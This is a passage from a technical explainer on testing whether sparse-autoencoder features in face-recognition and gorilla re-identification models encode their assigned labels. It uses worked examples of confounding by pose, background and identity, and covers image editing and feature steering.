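The two scores are more informative than the ratio. DINOv3-ViT and meFeM-B did about equally well on backgrounds, and their ratios differ mainly because meFeM-B was worse at recognising jaguars. Similarly, training MiewID-MSv2 on cutouts lowered its ratio to 0.31 because the model got better at recognising the animals, while its background score fell only from 0.151 to 0.148.

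The median ratio was 0.32 across the study's 102 models, most of which were trained further on the jaguars, and no other model reached 1. A high ratio shows that the background contains enough information to find other pictures of the same animal, perhaps because some come from the same encounter. It doesn't prove that a model relies on the background when the jaguar is visible.

The last column of the table shows how a mask can distort the result. When Rueda-Toicen and colleagues painted the jaguar black instead of replacing it with vegetation, its outline still revealed its pose and the framing of the picture. With the black mask, 12 of the 102 models had a ratio of at least 1, compared with three with the vegetation fill.

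### Replacing the background behind a face

The same approach can test whether a feature responds to the background. The researcher cuts out the person, places them on a different background and records the change in activation. The edit itself may also affect the activation, because it can introduce a sharp edge around the hair, lighting that doesn't match the scene, or a large area of flat colour. The test therefore needs a control edit, which for an outdoor picture is a different outdoor background added in the same way.

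Suppose the sunglasses feature has an average activation of 8.0 on a set of outdoor pictures. It falls to 7.2 with a different outdoor background and to 7.0 with an indoor one. Changing to another outdoor background already produces 0.8 of the 1.0 drop, so the change from outdoors to indoors accounts for only 0.2. If the activation had fallen to 3.5 with an indoor background, the feature would clearly depend on the setting.

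Two more edits help to interpret such a drop. One is to give indoor sunglasses pictures an outdoor background and see whether the activation rises. The other is to replace the person with plausible scenery, leaving only the background. If the activation stays high without the person, the background is enough to activate the feature. If it disappears, the feature may need both the sunglasses and the setting.

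Replacing the background leaves the outdoor light on the person's face, and the lenses may still reflect the original scene. A feature that responds to strong sunlight could therefore pass this test. Measuring the light on the skin separately, as in the list of properties above, can reveal such a feature.

These edits distinguish a biased set of images from a feature that uses the background. If outdoor scenes are common in the grid only because people wear sunglasses outdoors, replacing the background should have little more effect than the control. The label "sunglasses" may then be correct, even though the grid fits "outdoors" equally well. Enrichment can also miss a real dependence on the background. If every sunglasses picture in the dataset were outdoors, the enrichment relative to those pictures would be exactly 1, however much the feature depended on the setting. Revealing that dependence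 would require pictures that show sunglasses indoors or outdoor scenes without sunglasses, whether edited or found elsewhere.

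## Comparing images with identity and pose held fixed

A large dataset often already contains images that separate sunglasses from whatever usually appears with them. Some people wear sunglasses while facing the camera, others turn away without sunglasses on, and many appear both with and without them. Several methods select such images and compare the feature's activations on them. Stricter methods rule out more explanations but leave fewer images.

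All of these comparisons need images from the whole dataset, including those where the feature is inactive. Comparing only the images in the top-activating grid is misleading because they all have high activations. If either sunglasses or a turned head is enough to produce a high activation, a frontal face can only be in the grid because of its sunglasses, so the two properties would look like alternatives even if they were unrelated in the dataset.

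### One image per person

The simplest method is identity deduplication, which keeps one image of each person. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) used it in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* to find out which attributes influence the distances between face templates. They used about 30 CelebA images of each of 1,965 people. For each attribute, such as "smiling", they kept at most one image per person in the group with the attribute and one in the group without it, then cut both groups to the same size. Each group could therefore contain at most 1,965 of about 59,000 images.

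Keeping only one image per person affects rare features the most. Suppose a feature is active on 170 images in Glint360K, which has an average of 47 images per person. If everyone had exactly 47 images and the researcher kept one of each person at random, only three or four of the 170 would remain.

Which image is kept for each person matters as much as how many are kept. Suppose everyone has 20 pictures and one picture in five is a profile. About 99% of people will have at least one profile. If the feature responds much more strongly to profiles, keeping each person's strongest image will select a profile for almost everyone, while keeping a random image will select one for only 20%. So a set of strongest images with no repeated people can still consist almost entirely of turned heads.

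Choosing an image at random, without looking at the activations, avoids this. Repeating the draw several dozen times shows how much the result depends on which images are chosen. Keeping each person's most frontal image also holds pose roughly fixed, but the comparison then can't show how the feature responds to profiles.

Capping the number of images per person discards fewer images. With a cap of three, the top 100 from the example with 63 people shrinks to 69, the largest share held by one person falls from 18% to 4%, and the effective number of identities rises from 15.5 to about 55. The cap also preserves some within-person variation, but the three most frequent people still count three times as much as anyone else.

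### Single images and unseen individuals

Nolting and colleagues tested their gorilla probes in three ways that limit the influence of individuals. First, they used animals that neither the probe nor the re-identification model had seen in training. They trained the sex probe on 46 adults and maturing males and tested it on 21 others. The AUROC peaked at 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age, and reached 0.97 at best when they combined the scores from all of an animal's images. It was 1.00 on the training animals, so part of what the probes learned did not carry over to new animals.

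In the second test, they trained each sex probe on 46 images, one chosen at random for each gorilla, and repeated this 32 times. The probes still separated the sexes strongly in the middle and late layers. The sex direction therefore doesn't depend on many pictures of the same gorillas.

In the third test, removing one gorilla at a time barely changed the AUROC, but such a test can miss the influence of a small group. In the sunglasses grid where three people caused most of the apparent pose effect, removing the most frequent one lowers the average yaw only from 27 to about 23 degrees, still well above the dataset average of 14. Removing all three lowers it to 14.5.

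None of these tests holds pose or surroundings fixed. The heatmaps suggested that the model might use a nursing infant as a shortcut for identifying females. That shortcut would work as well for unseen females as for familiar ones, and a nursing infant could also appear in the single image chosen for each female.

### How SCOUT uses deduplication

The discovery stage of SCOUT applies deduplication to a much larger set of images. The first measure that Todorov and colleagues use to match features to a concept is selectivity:

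S = r⁺ − r⁻

Here r⁺ is the share of images with the concept that activate the feature, and r⁻ is the same share for images without the concept. The second measure, concept agreement (A), is the share of the images activating the feature most strongly that CLIP assigns to the concept, and it has to reach 80%. This check uses 10,000 images, one per person, covering almost 3% of the people in Glint360K.

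CLIP scores images against written descriptions. For "bald", the positive descriptions are "bald person", "hairless head" and "visible scalp", and the negative ones are "thick hair", "voluminous hair" and "hair parting". The same score is used to select the images for S and to evaluate the images for A. If CLIP gave swimming caps a high score for "bald", a feature for swimming caps could pass both checks. Todorov and colleagues use different descriptions when they later test changes to the templates, but they still score the images with CLIP.

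Neither measure takes yaw or background into account. Deduplication changes how often each person appears, but not which properties occur together. If 80% of sunglasses pictures are profiles, a random sunglasses picture of each person will usually be a profile. The same applies to outdoor backgrounds.

### Comparing within yaw bands

Stratification divides the images into groups that agree on a nuisance variable and makes the comparison inside each group. Suppose 80% of sunglasses images are profiles, compared with 20% of the other images, and the rest are all frontal. The table shows how often two invented features are active:

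| Feature | Faces | With sunglasses | Without sunglasses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows pose | Profile | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Follows pose | Frontal | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| Follows pose | All | 49% | 14.8% | 34.2 points |
| Follows sunglasses | Profile | 62% | 6% | 56 points |
| Follows sunglasses | Frontal | 58% | 4% | 54 points |
| Follows sunglasses | All | 61.2% | 4.4% | 56.8 points |

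The overall rates are averages weighted by pose. For the first feature with sunglasses, the calculation is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 = 49. Without sunglasses, it is 0.2 × 58 + 0.8 × 4 = 14.8. The difference of 34.2 points has two parts:

- **Pose:** (0.8 − 0.2) × (58 − 4) = 32.4 points
- **Sunglasses:** 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 points

So pose explains about 95% of the apparent sunglasses effect. The second feature passes because its difference remains large in both bands.

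The first feature's selectivity for sunglasses would be 0.34, high enough to look promising, but its low concept agreement would probably reveal the problem. If 2% of the dataset's images show sunglasses, only about 6% of the images that activate the feature do. Concept agreement would miss the problem with a feature that is active on 60% of profiles with sunglasses and on nothing else. That feature would have a selectivity of 0.48 and an agreement of 100%, although it never responds to sunglasses on a frontal face. The comparison within bands would show a 60-point difference for profiles and none for frontal faces.

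Stratification can use every image, but the smallest groups limit its precision. With 1,000 sunglasses images and 1,000 others, all of different people, only 200 images are profiles without sunglasses. The 95% interval around the 2-point difference for profiles runs from about −6 to 10 points, so a modest sunglasses effect remains possible. Wide bands also leave some pose differences, because the sunglasses wearers in the profile band may be turned further than the others. Narrower bands reduce this problem but contain fewer images.

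*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses the same method in a benchmark that asks models to judge whether photographs of animals show the same individual. Without restrictions, a hard pair showing one animal could be its left flank and its right flank, and the task would become matching viewpoints. The benchmark therefore selects its comparisons within viewpoint groups. In its hard condition, where judging by resemblance gives the wrong answer, 17 of 18 general models and one specialist model scored below chance.

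Pose can be held fixed at several viewpoints, including non-frontal ones. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), people arranged six pairs of computer-generated faces by similarity. In each trial, all the left faces shared one viewpoint and all the right faces shared another, and these viewpoints changed between trials. Pose therefore couldn't explain why one pair looked more alike than another in the same trial. The differences between the models being compared were also clearer than with frontal faces alone. The equivalent for a feature is to compare images within one pose band at a time and repeat this for several bands.

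### Matched pairs

Stratification becomes impractical when there are many nuisance variables. Five yaw bands, three levels of brightness, two settings and two sexes already produce 60 groups, many of which may be empty. Matching instead pairs each sunglasses picture with the most similar picture without sunglasses, then averages the difference in activation across the pairs.

Face recognition research shows how much this can change a conclusion. Recognition systems are often less accurate for women than for men, and hairstyles leave less of women's faces visible. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) masked all the images to the same face region, then matched each woman's image with the man's image that had the greatest overlap in visible face, measured as the number of pixels showing the face in both images divided by the number showing it in either. Women's error rate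 on pairs of photographs of the same person fell. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) found that the overall accuracy gap largely disappeared after they balanced how hairstyles cover the face. This held for two recognition systems and for both Caucasian and African-American faces.

Matching images controls only the properties they are matched on. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, built pairs of synthetic faces for five attributes: opaque eyewear, a beard, headwear, an open mouth and hair that covers much of the image. The faces in each pair differed in one attribute and matched on the other four. Faces matched only on these attributes can still differ in yaw, lighting and identity.

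Another approach is to match on overall similarity. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that two real images rarely agree on everything except the concept. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, for example. It therefore pairs images so that the total distance between their internal representations is as small as possible:

total distance = Σ ‖eₖ − e′ₖ‖

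Here eₖ is the representation of an image with one value of the concept, and e′ₖ is the representation of its partner with the other value.

Pairing images by the similarity of their representations can hide a real effect if the representations come from the same model as the feature, because images with similar representations also have similar activations. Matching on measured properties, or on a separate model's representations, avoids this problem.

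*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) shows why a correlation with labels isn't enough. It compares how well SAE features fit human labels with how the features respond to pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. Larger SAEs fitted the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the attribute itself.

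### The same person with and without the concept

The best match for someone in sunglasses is the same person without them. For each person, the researcher subtracts the average activation without sunglasses from the average with them, then averages these differences across people. This removes everything that stays the same about a person, including properties that nobody measured.

Suitable pictures can be hard to find. *Feature Representation in Deep Metric Embeddings* (2021) tested whether face templates distinguish pictures of one person with and without a beard or glasses. The datasets from its other experiments contained too few such pictures, so the researchers collected images of nine people from the internet. The templates distinguished beards, thick-framed glasses and sunglasses, but not facial expressions. Nine people are enough to show that sunglasses can affect the templates,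 but too few to estimate the typical size of the effect.

Some concepts hardly vary within a person. Leroy and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if an attribute is the same in all of someone's images and highest if it is present in half. In CelebA, entropy is low for "male" and "bald" and high for "smiling" and "mouth slightly open". The attributes that varied least tended to have the strongest effect on distances between templates, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.66 in the five models they tested. Comparisons within a person are therefore least practical for many of the concepts that face models represent most strongly.

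Medical researchers face a similar loss of data. *Hormonal contraception and the risk of suicidal behaviour* compared periods when the same woman did and didn't use contraception, so women who always or never used it during the study could not contribute. The people who remain may also be unusual. *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* discusses this concern for sibling comparisons, which exclude families with one child. In a face dataset, people photographed both with and without sunglasses may mostly be celebrities with many pictures.

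Pose can also differ between pictures of the same person. If someone is photographed in sunglasses from the side on the street but without them from the front at formal events, sunglasses and yaw are confounded in that person's pictures, as they are in the dataset. Comparing only pictures of the same person may even make the confounding worse. *Associations Between General and Specific Psychopathology Factors and 10-Year Clinically Relevant Outcomes* notes that comparing only siblings who differ can amplify confounding from anything they don't share. Comparing pictures of one person within the same yaw band is safer, but it requires even more pictures of each person.

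### Regression with a term for each person

Regression can combine comparisons within people and yaw bands without requiring exact pairs:

activation = person + b × sunglasses + yaw band + error

The person term is a separate constant for each person in the dataset, and each yaw band has its own constant. The sunglasses variable is 1 if the picture shows sunglasses and 0 otherwise, so b estimates how much sunglasses change the activation for the same person in the same yaw band. If the outcome is whether the feature is active, b is a difference in percentage points. *Drug Use, Family Support, and Depressive Symptoms Among Latinx Sexual Minority Men* used this kind of model to remove the effects of all stable personal characteristics, measured or not.

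People who always or never wear sunglasses don't directly contribute to b, though their pictures help estimate the effect of yaw. The standard error should be clustered by person, since images of the same person aren't independent. Lighting, background and anything else that changes between pictures remain uncontrolled unless the model includes them.

A mixed-effects model is a common alternative. *Face Recognition In Children* (2022) used one to study match scores, with a separate starting level for each child, treated as a random draw from a wider population. This approach can include people who wear sunglasses in all or none of their images, but it also draws on differences between people, which allows some confounding by identity to return. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) describes earlier work that used related models and included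 glasses as a variable. The effects differed considerably between recognition algorithms, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

A single value of b also can't show whether a feature responds only to a combination of attributes. If a feature responds to sunglasses only on profiles, b would fall between the large effect on profiles and the lack of effect at other yaws. Estimating b separately for each yaw band would show the difference.

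### Too few comparable images

Matching discards more data as the concept and the nuisance variable become more closely linked. With 1,000 sunglasses images that are 80% profiles and 1,000 images without sunglasses that are 20% profiles, matching on pose gives 400 pairs. If the shares are 98% and 2%, it gives only 40. Requiring the same identity or background may leave no pairs.

Regression can't separate the effects of sunglasses and yaw if every sunglasses picture shows a profile and every other picture shows a frontal face. A model that treats yaw as a number, instead of dividing it into bands, may still return an answer when the yaw ranges don't overlap, but that answer depends on the assumption that activation changes linearly with yaw across the gap. Without overlap, the researcher needs new or edited images, or a broader label such as "sunglasses on turned heads".

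### Errors in the yaw estimates

If the yaw estimates are wrong, controlling for them removes only part of the confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, demonstrate this with invented data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise with temperature, and their correlation is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat reduces it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the false relationship remained after controlling for the ratings 92% of the time.

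The same thing happens with yaw bands. Suppose a feature depends only on pose and is active on 60% of profiles and 5% of frontal faces. As before, 80% of the sunglasses images and 20% of the others are profiles. If the software puts 10% of the images in the wrong band, the results are:

| Estimated band | With sunglasses | Without sunglasses | False difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 58.5% | 43.1% | 15.4 points |
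| Frontal | 21.9% | 6.5% | 15.4 points |

The software wrongly places many frontal faces in the profile band without sunglasses, which lowers that band's activation rate. It also wrongly places many profiles in the frontal band with sunglasses, which raises the rate there. Sunglasses therefore appear to increase activation in both bands, although they have no effect.

A larger dataset makes this mistake more convincing because the false difference becomes statistically significant. Excluding images near the boundary between bands helps. With Parde and colleagues' five bands, for example, the comparison could use only faces below 18 degrees and above 72. Checking a sample by hand shows how many errors remain.

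### Errors in the concept labels

Errors in the sunglasses labels work in the opposite direction and can make a good feature look confounded. The invented dataset has 10,000 people with 20 images each, and 400 of those people wear sunglasses in some of their images, 4,000 images in total. Suppose the labelling software labels all 4,000 correctly but also reports sunglasses in 1% of the other images. About two-thirds of the images labelled as having sunglasses would then actually have them, so an ordinary comparison would still show about two-thirds of the effect.

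A comparison within people would find a much smaller difference, because the software would wrongly report sunglasses at least once for about 1,750 of the 9,600 people who never wear them. These people would outnumber the 400 real wearers by more than four to one. If everyone counts equally, the measured effect would be about a fifth of its real size. A researcher might conclude that identity explains most of the original difference, when labelling errors caused the drop. Checking the labels of people with only one or two apparent sunglasses pictures would remove most of these errors.

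Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in simulations of sibling studies in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*. Every simulated effect was real and free of confounding, but comparing siblings showed no effect when 40% of the variation in the measured cause was error and the siblings' measurements had a correlation of 0.6. Siblings share much of the real variation, so subtracting one sibling's measurement from the other's removes it and leaves mostly error.

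### Controlling for part of the concept

Controlling for a variable can also remove the effect under study. Sunglasses darken the area around the eyes, and a feature may detect them that way. Matching images on that darkness would then make a good sunglasses feature appear to fail. *Regression and Causality* (2020) states the general rule that an estimate of a cause's total effect should not control for a step between the cause and its outcome, or for anything that follows from that step. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends adjusting for variables that precede the cause and influence the cause, the outcome or both.

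Yaw is a suitable control for sunglasses because wearing them doesn't turn the head. It would be a poor control for "only one ear visible", since turning the head is what usually hides an ear. Controlling for identity can cause a similar problem for hair features. According to *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026), labels describing only a person's hair can be used to determine, with 79.81% accuracy, whether two face images show the same person. Comparing each person only with themselves would therefore remove much of the variation in hair that a hair feature should detect.

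Sometimes it isn't clear whether a variable is a confound or part of the concept. Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022), in *Confounds in neuroimaging*, predicted people's grip strength from several types of brain scan. The predictions explained between 11% and 54% of the variation in strength, but at most 7.5% after a correction for sex. The scans may have predicted strength only because they reveal sex, or the correction may have removed real information about strength. A "strong jaw" feature could be ambiguous in the same way. If its effect disappears after matching on sex, it may respond to sex in general, or to differences in jaw shape that are mostly differences between men and women. Comparing men who have different jaws but similar beards, hair and age, then doing the same for women, would help distinguish these possibilities if the dataset contains enough such people.

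## Editing images, steering the feature and settling the label

If a dataset has too few frontal faces with sunglasses, or too few turned heads without them, a researcher can make the missing pictures by editing photographs or rendering faces. The feature's activations on these pictures show what in an image activates it. Steering instead changes the feature inside the model and shows what the model then does. A feature may respond only to sunglasses and still have almost no effect on whether the model matches two photographs of a person.

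The clearest evidence that what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the output comes from language models. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 SAE features from every layer of two sizes of Gemma 2. For each feature, they listed the words that its weights should make the model more likely to write. An input score measured how many of the words that activated the feature were on that list, and an output score measured how much strengthening the feature promoted the listed words. Few features scored high on both. One feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero, and strengthening it a lot only made the model repeat "school". Another had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it made the model write about hair.

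This is partly because an SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly an image activates the feature, and the decoder vector determines what the feature contributes when the SAE rebuilds the model's activity. Editing an image tests the encoder vector, while steering moves the activity along the decoder vector.

### Removing the labelled attribute

Rot and colleagues tested five of their labels by editing images that activated the corresponding features. They removed the beard, cap, glasses or bindi, and added hair to bald men. They used 62 pairs of original and edited images for "bindi" and 16 pairs for each of the other features.

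| Feature | Activation before | Activation after | Number of active features | Similarity of the two templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men, beards | 1.67 | 0.00 | 942 → 940 | 0.73 |
| Bald white men | 0.47 | 0.02 | 199 → 199 | 0.75 |
| Baseball caps | 1.52 | 0.00 | 942 → 941 | 0.68 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.17 | 0.002 | 302 → 300 | 0.88 |
| Bindi | 1.73 | 0.39 | 942 → 941 | 0.58 |

Activation fell almost to zero for four of the features and by 77% for "bindi". This is good evidence that identity alone doesn't activate them. One person appears often in the top-activating images for "baseball caps", but a feature for that person should have stayed active without the cap, since the edited faces still matched the originals on average.

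The edits tested only part of each label. Removing a beard shows that the beard matters, but not whether the person has to be old or male. Adding hair tests "bald" but not "white" or "men". The drop to zero may also exaggerate a moderate effect, because the SAE behind three of these features sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. A control edit, such as changing the colour of a collar, would show how much of the drop comes from editing itself.

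The nearly constant number of active features doesn't show that the edits switched off only the labelled feature, as Rot and colleagues conclude, because the count would be the same if fifty other features switched off and fifty new ones switched on. The templates' reported lengths and similarity imply that removing a bindi moved the template by about 23 units. If the feature's decoder vector has length 1, the drop in its activation accounts for only about 1.3 of those units. The similarities for "bindi" also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If they followed a bell curve, about four of the 62 edited faces would no longer match the original person at the recognition threshold of 0.25.

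In a second check, Rot and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on the 256 strongest and 256 weakest images for each feature. For "young male Asians", a classifier labelled 250 of the strongest images as Asian and 244 as male. For "infants", another put 239 of the strongest images in the youngest age group, up to two years, and none of the weakest. Some details in the feature labels matched fewer images. Only 172 of the strongest images for "bald white men" were classified as white, although some of the others may have been misclassified.

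Like the survey, such counts can't separate properties that occur together in the strongest images.

### Changing sunglasses and yaw separately

A full test needs four pictures of each person: facing the camera and turned to the side, each with and without sunglasses. If A is the feature's average activation over all the people, three comparisons matter:

- **Sunglasses effect at a fixed yaw:** A(sunglasses) − A(no sunglasses), calculated once for frontal faces and once for turned heads.
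- **Yaw effect with sunglasses fixed:** A(turned) − A(frontal), calculated once with sunglasses and once without.
- **Interaction:** the sunglasses effect on turned heads minus the sunglasses effect on frontal faces.

A large interaction means the feature depends on the combination. The confidence intervals should again come from resampling people. If the sunglasses effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 2, fifty people are enough to estimate its average to within about 0.6.

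The pictures should show people who don't appear in the grid, with a few of the most frequent people from the grid as a separate group. As in the mirror test, the starting pictures should cover the whole range of activation. It also helps to test both removing and adding sunglasses, because the two edits introduce different errors. When sunglasses are removed, the editor has to invent the eyes, while adding them covers real ones. A feature for sunglasses should respond to both edits. Adding clear glasses with the same editor is a useful control because it changes the same part of the face without darkening it.

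It also helps to record the feature's activation before the SAE sets negative values to zero. Suppose this value is −5 for a bare frontal face, and sunglasses and a turned head each add 4. Either property alone brings it to −1, which the SAE outputs as zero, and both together bring it to 3. Someone who saw only the SAE's outputs might conclude that neither property matters alone, even though each raises the value most of the way to zero.

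### Rendered faces

Rendering software gives the most exact control. The faces in SynthFace come from three-dimensional models, so the same software could show one head at any angle with the same skin, glasses and light. But turning the head under a fixed lamp also changes the shading on the face, and moving the camera around the head changes the background. A plain background and lamps that turn with the head avoid both problems.

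The main risk of using rendered faces is that a feature learned from photographs may hardly respond to them. The first rendering should include everything in the grid that might matter, such as sunglasses, a turned head and bright light. If it activates the feature about as strongly as real photographs do, the researcher can start removing properties. If it doesn't, either the renderings are unsuitable or the feature responds to something they lack, such as the faces of the three people.

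### Unwanted changes by image editors

Text-guided editors often change more in a real photograph than the instruction asks for. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) used six editors to apply sequences of four edits to celebrity photographs, producing about a million images. On average, 100 instructions led to 25 unrequested changes, such as a new hair colour when the instruction concerned only the hairstyle.

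Editing accessories such as glasses and hats caused fewer problems than editing pose. For four of the five editors tested on CelebA photographs, 100 instructions to add or change an accessory produced 8 to 14 unrequested changes, compared with 10 to 20 for pose. They scored 73 to 88 out of 100 for carrying out accessory edits and 47 to 68 for pose edits. Similarity to other photographs of the same person fell by 25–34% during accessory edits and 32–53% during pose edits. These figures are averages over four successive edits, so a single edit probably does less damage. The fifth editor, Flux-Dev, was much worse on every measure.

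For the sunglasses test, it is therefore safer to use an image editor only for the sunglasses. The change in yaw can come from real frontal and side photographs of the same person, preferably taken in one session, or from rendered images.

The count of unrequested changes is uncertain. Nair and colleagues used a language model to list each picture's hair, facial hair, hat, glasses and head position before and after the edit. Its lists agreed with human annotators only 80% of the time, so some of the counted changes are probably its mistakes. Changes in lighting or skin tone were not counted. The editors made more unrequested changes to pictures of old people and of men, especially dark-skinned men. A feature could seem to respond differently in these groups only because the editing was worse.

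*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports that describing a person's visible features in the prompt reduced unwanted changes to identity but also made the requested edit less successful. Measuring every edited picture is more dependable than adding detail to the prompt. A separate recognition model can check identity, and the tools from the earlier checks can compare yaw, brightness and sharpness. Researchers should set the limits for discarding a pair before they look at the activations, because otherwise it is tempting to discard the pairs that contradict the label.

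A short list of permitted edits also makes the results easier to interpret. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a language model could propose at most one change per street scene from a fixed list, such as turning a traffic light from green to red or removing a pedestrian. The software skipped scenes where no listed edit applied. For the sunglasses feature, the permitted edits could be adding sunglasses, removing them, replacing them with clear glasses, and adding a cap.

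A researcher can decide where to edit by first tracing which parts of the image drive the activation. Han and colleagues inserted patches into images and found that patches chosen by tracing causes restored or suppressed a feature more effectively than patches where its activation was highest. If the ear and jaw strongly affected a supposed sunglasses feature, that would be a reason to test pose first.

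### When generated pairs help

Another way to make pairs is to start from the model's internal representation. Meissen and colleagues took the representation of an image, moved it along the feature's direction to a high and then a low activation, and used a diffusion model to turn each result into a picture. Ideally, the two pictures differ only in what the feature encodes. GPT-4.1 then labelled each feature from these pairs.

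On SynthFace, the generated pairs gave an average F1 of 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when the inactive images were random real ones. On the other datasets, the generated pairs lowered the score, from 68.4% to 60.5% for tumour images and from 69.6% to 65.2% for satellite images.

Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of concept in each dataset. Many concepts in the synthetic faces are local additions, such as glasses or a hat, and it is clear what the same face looks like without them. Concepts such as "open water" or densely packed cells fill the image, so removing them means replacing almost everything, and it isn't clear with what. The diffusion model reproduced the representations of satellite images at least as well as those of faces (average similarity was 0.84 for satellite images and 0.75 for faces), which suggests that poor reconstruction wasn't the main problem.

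Even for faces, the benefit of generated pairs depended on the labelling model. With the smaller Qwen3-VL, they scored 64.7%, below the 66.9% for random images. The two methods also succeeded on different features. Of the 512 SynthFace features, 54 had a label scoring above 0.75 only with generated pairs and 60 only with random images, so it makes sense to try both.

Sunglasses are a good candidate for this method because they are local and removable. Yaw is less suitable because turning the head changes most of a face image. The pairs also depend on which things the diffusion model has learned to generate together. If moving along the feature's direction adds both sunglasses and sunshine, an edit that changes only the sunglasses is still needed to determine which of the two the feature encodes.

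### How steering works

To steer a feature, Stevens and colleagues pass the model's activity through the SAE, change one feature's value and rebuild the activity. They then add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, since otherwise the model's output could change even if nobody had touched the feature. The steps amount to

x′ = x + (a′ − a) × d

where x is the original activity, a is the feature's activation, a′ is the new value and d is the decoder vector. Setting a′ to zero removes the feature's contribution. The rest of the model then runs on x′, and the researcher compares the outputs. In a network that labels each part of a scene, Stevens and colleagues could suppress concepts such as "sand" or "grass" while preserving the other elements of the scene.

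Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* that only 10–15% of neurons and SAE features were steerable, meaning that changing them had a sufficiently precise effect on the output. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence against a label based on image edits. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering one feature in a language model also changes others, and that its effect can differ between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that steering can have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Reports of an average effect over many images should therefore include the share of images on which the effect reversed.

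### Steering face templates

Todorov and colleagues steered features in face templates, which are the final output of a recognition model. With no layers left to run, the direct effect is on how well the template matches others. To see what the feature adds, they also used decoders, which draw a face from a template. The changed template is

x′ = (x + α × d) / ‖x + α × d‖

where x and d both have length 1, α is the strength of the change, and the division restores the template's length to 1.

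Todorov and colleagues increased the features they had linked to "bald" in 100 random templates for each of four recognition models, then used CLIP to score the decoded faces for baldness. At a strength of 0.4, the score rose by between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the recognition model. For the scoring, they used five positive and five negative descriptions that they had not used to find the features. They repeated the calculation with all 100 ways of choosing three of each, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of words.

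For four other concepts, they decoded the same changed templates with both DeepFace Decoder, which predicts the picture directly, and Arc2Face, a separately trained diffusion model. The scores rose with both, although by different amounts, so the results probably don't come from a peculiarity of one decoder.

Steering had little effect on recognition. Todorov and colleagues changed one template in each pair by a strength of 1, trying every feature in turn, and measured how often the model failed to match two photographs of the same person. The failure rate was 0.20–0.33% before the change, depending on the model, and at most 0.73% with the most disruptive feature. Much of this stability follows from geometry. If d is at right angles to x, the similarity between the original and changed templates is

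1 / √(1 + α²)

or 0.93 at a strength of 0.4 and 0.71 at a strength of 1, whatever the feature means. Random directions would probably leave most matches intact too. The preserved identity is useful to someone who wants to edit templates, but it isn't evidence that the label is correct.

### Steering the gorilla model

Nolting and colleagues steered a middle layer of their gorilla model so that the later layers had to process the change. For each image, they added the direction of their sex probe to the layer's activity to push it toward the opposite sex. The model then compared the image with pictures of other gorillas, and the majority among the five closest matches decided which gorilla it most resembled.

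Steering at a strength of 16 changed the closest gorilla from one of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of the images. Steering in random directions did this for less than 4%. Fewer than 1% of the steered images were unusually far from all the normal ones, so the effect didn't come from ruining the representation. At a strength of 64, nearly all of them were, and the results became meaningless. Steering by age worked less well. It had a substantial effect only at strengths where many images were already outside the normal range.

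Nolting and colleagues chose the layer with the best balance between steering effect and damage, so 24% is close to the best case. They also excluded pictures of the same gorilla because these cluster so tightly that steering could not have changed the match. The result therefore concerns which other gorilla the animal resembles, and doesn't mean that steering made the model misidentify a quarter of the gorillas.

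The comparison with random directions shows that the probe's direction has a specific effect on matching, but not that the direction encodes sex alone. If it partly encodes the presence of a nursing infant, adding it to a picture of a male would make the picture more similar to those of nursing females. The closest gorilla would then be female, and the test would count this as a successful change of sex. Repeating the experiment with nursing pictures removed from both the probe's training data and the possible matches would show how much of the effect remains.

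### When the decoder or judge shares the confound

The same problem affects decoded faces. Suppose a feature encodes strong sunlight, and the decoder was trained on photographs in which people in strong sunlight often wear sunglasses. Strengthening the feature may make the decoder draw sunglasses. CLIP will correctly detect the sunglasses, and the researcher will conclude that the feature encodes them.

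A second decoder trained on similar photographs may do the same, and new descriptions for CLIP won't help because the sunglasses really are in the picture. CLIP can also introduce its own error if it associates sunlight with the word "sunglasses" and raises the score when the eyes are bare. Todorov and colleagues used CLIP both to find the features and to score the decoded faces, so different descriptions could still share this association.

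Three additional checks make the test more convincing:

- **Measure everything that changed.** If brightness rises as much as the sunglasses score, the decoded pictures don't separate the two explanations.
- **Steer other directions by the same amount.** These should include random directions and, if possible, a known direction for brightness or yaw. If the brightness direction also produces sunglasses, the decoder has linked the two.
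- **Use a different judge.** People who see only the eye region can decide whether sunglasses are present without being influenced by the rest of the picture.

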